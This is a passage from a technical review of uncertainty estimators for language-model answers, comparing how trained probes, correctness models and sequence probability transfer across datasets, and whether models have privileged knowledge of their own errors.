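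Stacey, Orgad and colleagues (2026), in *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness*, trained more than 2,000 probes and heads to measure how quickly performance falls as the test data become less familiar. They used 1,800 training examples in every setting. They measured ranking with the prediction-rejection ratio (PRR), which tracks the quality of the remaining answers as the most doubtful ones are removed. Random removal scores 0 and perfect removal scores 1, so a negative score is worse than chance. The table shows averages for Llama 3.1 8B over three sets of short-answer questions.

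| Estimator | Trained on the test dataset's own training data | Trained on many other datasets, some with the same task | Trained on one other dataset, same task | Trained on several datasets, different task | Trained on one dataset, different task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Azaria and Mitchell's classifier, middle layer | 0.63 | 0.46 | 0.26 | 0.35 | 0.32 |
| Azaria and Mitchell's classifier, last layer | 0.54 | 0.26 | −0.12 | −0.14 | 0.18 |
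| UHead, one layer | 0.63 | 0.17 | 0.24 | 0.16 | 0.08 |
| Lookback Lens | 0.27 | 0.00 | −0.03 | −0.13 | 0.19 |
| Sequence probability, no training | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.57 |

Sequence probability, the probability the model gave to its whole answer, beat all four trained estimators in every setting except the familiar one. It probably did well because short answers differ little in length and phrasing. On longer outputs (summaries and answers to medical research questions), it scored −0.01. The best trained estimator scored 0.32 on familiar data but at most 0.12 on unfamiliar data, so no method worked well.

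UHead did much worse here than in Shelmanov and colleagues' own tests, but the tests differed. Shelmanov and colleagues designed UHead to score single claims and trained the Mistral version on about 68,000 of them, while Stacey and colleagues used it to score whole answers after training on 1,800. Stacey and colleagues report similar findings with two or four times as much data, still far less than the original training set. The results are therefore stronger evidence against the design when labels are scarce than against the heads that Shelmanov and colleagues released.

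The choice of layer had a large effect only when the classifiers were tested on unfamiliar data. In a smaller comparison averaged over two models, a classifier on the middle layer scored 0.58 and one on the last layer scored 0.52 when trained on the test dataset. When trained on a different task, they scored 0.25 and −0.05. This strengthens the suspicion that Kapoor and colleagues' frozen probe made frozen models look worse than they are because it read only the last layer. Averaging the hidden states over the response also worked better than reading only the last token.

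Some of the apparent failure came from using AlignScore to judge the answers, as the table does. When a language model judged them instead, the middle-layer classifier scored 0.68 on familiar data and 0.45 after training on one dataset from a different task, a much smaller drop than in the table. The choice of grader mattered even more for long answers. When AlignScore judged the results, a classifier trained on a language model's grades scored −0.08 even on familiar data, compared with 0.39 for one trained on AlignScore's grades. The two graders evidently apply different standards to long answers, and a classifier learns the standard it is trained on.

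Stacey and colleagues also built a simple safeguard. It measures how far an answer's hidden state lies from those in the training data, and relies more on sequence probability as the distance grows. For short answers from Llama, it scored 0.66 on familiar data, 0.61 with many other training datasets and 0.57 in the remaining settings. It kept any benefit from training and otherwise lost almost nothing. It didn't help with long answers, because sequence probability isn't a useful signal there.

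### AUROC and ECE on familiar and unfamiliar tasks

None of those estimators was an adapter, and PRR doesn't measure calibration. Damani and colleagues fill part of this gap with the methods they compared with their own. To score answers from a Qwen2.5-7B model trained with a reward for correctness, they fine-tuned a second copy of Qwen2.5-7B as a classifier and fitted a linear probe to the last layer. The second copy is at least as flexible as an adapter, since all its weights can change. They trained these estimators on either HotpotQA or mathematics problems and tested them on the same kind of question and on five or six other datasets.

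| Estimator | Training data | AUROC, same task | AUROC, other tasks | ECE, same task | ECE, other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned model, cross-entropy loss | HotpotQA | 0.66 | 0.58 | 7% | 24% |
| Fine-tuned model, Brier loss | HotpotQA | 0.65 | 0.60 | 9% | 33% |
| Linear probe | HotpotQA | 0.55 | 0.53 | 10% | 38% |
| Answer probability | None (tested on HotpotQA) | 0.72 | 0.60 | 36% | 42% |
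| Fine-tuned model, cross-entropy loss | Mathematics | 0.78 | 0.55 | 10% | 33% |
| Fine-tuned model, Brier loss | Mathematics | 0.78 | 0.57 | 10% | 27% |
| Linear probe | Mathematics | 0.65 | 0.53 | 13% | 30% |
| Answer probability | None (tested on mathematics) | 0.52 | 0.52 | 26% | 43% |

The estimators trained on mathematics lost nearly all their ability to rank answers on other tasks, and calibration error at least roughly doubled in every trained case. On HotpotQA, the answer's own probability ranked answers better than any of the trained estimators, although it was badly overconfident.

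These losses are much larger than in Xiao and colleagues' transfer from MMLU to TriviaQA, where AUROC didn't fall. The variety of the training data probably accounts for much of the difference, since MMLU covers many subjects, while each of these estimators was trained on one kind of question. The results for the middle-layer classifier support this explanation, because it did better when trained on several datasets from a different task than on one dataset from the same task. Damani and colleagues also had less reason to optimize these estimators than their own method, which may explain some of the difference.

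Part of an estimator's advantage on familiar data can come from response length. *U-Space* (2026) trained five methods on 256 graded responses from one benchmark and tested them on others. One probe's average AUROC fell from 0.754 on the familiar benchmark to 0.616 on unfamiliar ones. With a control for response length, it fell from 0.720 to 0.635. Length therefore helped the probe on the familiar benchmark and slightly hurt it elsewhere, which is expected if long answers are more likely to be wrong in some tasks but not in others.

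Probes transfer more easily between related tasks. *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right* (2025) reports that both AUROC and calibration transferred well between two sets of mathematics problems, GSM8K and MATH. Probes trained on either set were less well calibrated on the harder AIME contest, and transfer between logic puzzles and mathematics was unstable. However, *Toward Better Generalisation in Uncertainty Estimators* (2025) found that single-layer probes performed much worse on new datasets even when the format, multiple-choice or short-answer, stayed the same.

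### What would count as private knowledge

If estimators learn so much from the type of question, it is unclear whether they detect anything specific to the model that wrote the answer. Kadavath and colleagues saw P(IK) as a form of self-knowledge. On this view, a model's internal states contain private information about its own errors. The opposing view is that the question and answer contain nearly everything useful for predicting errors, so any capable model can judge the answer.

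*Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) proposes a strict standard, under which a model has privileged access to its own state only if it can report on that state better than another model given the same prompt and text. The paper applies this standard to sampling temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses its words. A model writes a sentence at a high or low temperature, and then the same model and several others try to tell which it was. An erratic sentence suggests a high temperature to any reader, so a correct guess isn't enough to show introspection.

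A language model's hidden states depend only on its weights and the tokens it has processed. If it rereads its own answer after the same prompt and reasoning, it computes the same states as when it wrote the answer, apart from rounding. Any private information it has about its errors must therefore come from its weights rather than from a memory of writing the answer. For example, a model that gave a wrong date might process that date in a distinctive way, perhaps because its weights store the fact only weakly. Another model reading the same text would not process it that way because its weights are different.

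### One estimator for many models

Xiao and colleagues make the strongest case that a model has no special access to whether its own answers are correct. Their Generalized Correctness Model is the Qwen3-8B estimator tuned with low-rank adapters on graded answers from eight models. Its input includes the name of the model that wrote each answer.

On MMLU, the estimator trained on several models' answers together did better than estimators trained on each model's answers separately. AUROC rose from 0.857 to 0.890 for Llama 3.1 8B and from 0.811 to 0.865 for Gemma 3 27B. It also predicted Qwen3-8B's errors better (0.867) than a Qwen3-8B trained only on its own answers (0.835). Phi-3-mini's answers were not in the training data, but the estimator still did better on them (0.876) than one trained on Phi-3-mini's own answers (0.853). The same approach worked on Spider, a test of writing database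 queries.

The general estimator saw about eight times as many graded answers as each specific one, so some of its advantage may come from more data. Its record of each model's strengths seems to matter less than the paper's title suggests. When the researchers hid the model names and showed only the chosen option, AUROC fell from 0.852 to 0.847. The estimator apparently learned mostly how to judge answers in general.

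The more direct test of self-knowledge is to have two models predict their own success and each other's. Qwen2.5-72B and Llama3-70B suit this test well because they have the same number of layers and the same hidden-state size. The table gives AUROC on MMLU after fine-tuning.

| Model making the prediction | Qwen's success, from the question | Llama's success, from the question | Qwen's success, with its answer | Llama's success, with its answer |
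|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.763 | 0.753 | 0.838 | 0.875 |
| Llama3-70B | 0.732 | 0.747 | 0.784 | 0.788 |

Qwen is the more accurate model on MMLU (83.5% against 78.3%), so it tends to make better predictions about either model. One can remove this difference by adding the two self-predictions, subtracting the two cross-predictions and halving the result:

From the question: (0.763 + 0.747 − 0.732 − 0.753) / 2 = +0.013

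With the answer: (0.838 + 0.788 − 0.784 − 0.875) / 2 = −0.017

The same calculation for Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B gives +0.009 and −0.014. In both pairs, the models were about one point better at predicting their own success from the question alone, but one to two points worse at judging their own answers. Each AUROC has a standard error of nearly one point, so these differences could be noise, although the agreement between the two pairs is suggestive.

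A plausible reason for the disadvantage is that a model that learned something false will tend to rate the resulting false answer as correct, while another model may have learned the right fact. Results without fine-tuning fit this explanation. Gemma 3 4B's AUROC on its own answers was 0.587, while Qwen3-8B reached 0.822 on the same answers. Qwen3-8B judged answers from five models, including itself, and did worst on its own.

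### Questions on which models disagree

Ashuach and colleagues object that such comparisons can hide private knowledge, because models mostly succeed and fail on the same questions. They therefore trained probes on all the questions but tested them only on those that exactly one of the two models got right. The probes read the hidden state at the end of the question, before any answer.

The answering model's own states were more informative than other models' states in all nine combinations of three models and three factual datasets. This advantage was near zero until about the tenth to fifteenth layer, which fits the idea that it comes from recalling facts. There was no advantage in mathematics. On GSM1K, a set of school mathematics problems, other models' states were usually more informative, perhaps because a problem's structure determines how hard it is for any model.

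The factual advantage is statistically solid but small. When the researchers added the larger Qwen3-32B as a rival predictor, the three original models' advantage on TriviaQA was 0.015 to 0.034 averaged over layers, and 0.030 to 0.081 at the best layers. The published gaps imply layer-averaged AUROCs of only about 0.50 to 0.57 for a model's own states, so even these barely predicted which model would be right.

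The test also puts the other model at a disadvantage. On every question in the subset, one model is right and the other is wrong, so if the other model's states partly reflect its own chance of success, that information is misleading every time. The result is still evidence that hidden states contain something specific to each model, but it exaggerates the benefit of using the states of the model being predicted on ordinary questions. On the full factual test sets, only Gemma 2 9B's states predicted its own success clearly better than the best rival's states did. Its states were also unusually good at predicting other models' success, so they may just be better predictors in general.

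The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Ashuach and colleagues tested predictions made from the question alone. In that setting, Xiao and colleagues' figures also show slight signs of a self-advantage. Those signs disappear when the estimator reads the answer, as most systems in this field do.

A model may be better at predicting what it will do than whether it will be right. In *Me, Myself, and π*, Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) asked models to predict their own behaviour, such as the fifth word of a reply or their eventual choice in an ethical dilemma, without reasoning first. Models generally predicted themselves better than other models predicted them (p = 0.021). A model's weights determine its choice in a dilemma, but whether an answer is true also depends on facts outside the model, so a model could predict its answer exactly and still fail to predict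 that the answer is wrong.

### The same answer read by two models

Gupta and Buscaldi (2026), in *External Observers May See More Clearly*, trained classifiers to find the first token of each hallucinated passage in Mistral 7B's answers. The classifiers used hidden states from either Mistral or SmolLM2, a model with 1.7 billion parameters, with both models processing the same text. SmolLM2's states gave a higher PR-AUC with three of the five classifiers, and Mistral's did with the two simplest. The best classifier had a PR-AUC of 0.242 with SmolLM2's states and 0.221 with Mistral's, compared with 0.005 for random guessing.

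An observer about a quarter of Mistral's size did roughly as well, so the observer's greater knowledge can't explain the result. But the test text contained only 57 hallucinated passages, and the researchers ran each experiment once. The answers were also meant to rely on supplied documents, so finding an error mostly required comparing two texts. Any competent reader can do that, so private knowledge was unlikely to help.

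The same limitation applies to other detectors that use a separate model. *Grounding Probes* (2026) reports AUROCs of 0.879 to 0.894 for probes on a model that only reads another model's document-based answer, but it does not probe the answering model's own states. *Hallucination Detection via Activations of Open-Weight Proxy Analyzers* (2026) tests seven observer models with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters and finds that model family matters more than size. Neither result settles whether detecting some errors in answers given from memory requires the answering model's own weights.

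An experiment that could settle this would use two models of similar size and accuracy. Each would answer the same factual questions from memory several times, and both would then read every answer. Researchers would train identical estimators on each model's states to predict whether each model's answers are correct. They would test the estimators on right and wrong answers to the same question, so that recognising hard questions couldn't help. If a model's states contain private information about its own correctness, they should on average predict it better than the other model's states do, even though both models read the same text. Otherwise, the model's own states should predict it equally well or slightly worse.

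None of these studies meets all of those conditions. Xiao and colleagues' pair of large models comes closest, but one model was more accurate, and the comparisons mixed easy and hard questions. Xiao and colleagues also tested on only about 3,500 answers per model, too few to reliably detect a difference of one AUROC point. Reducing the standard error to a third of a point would take roughly 25,000.
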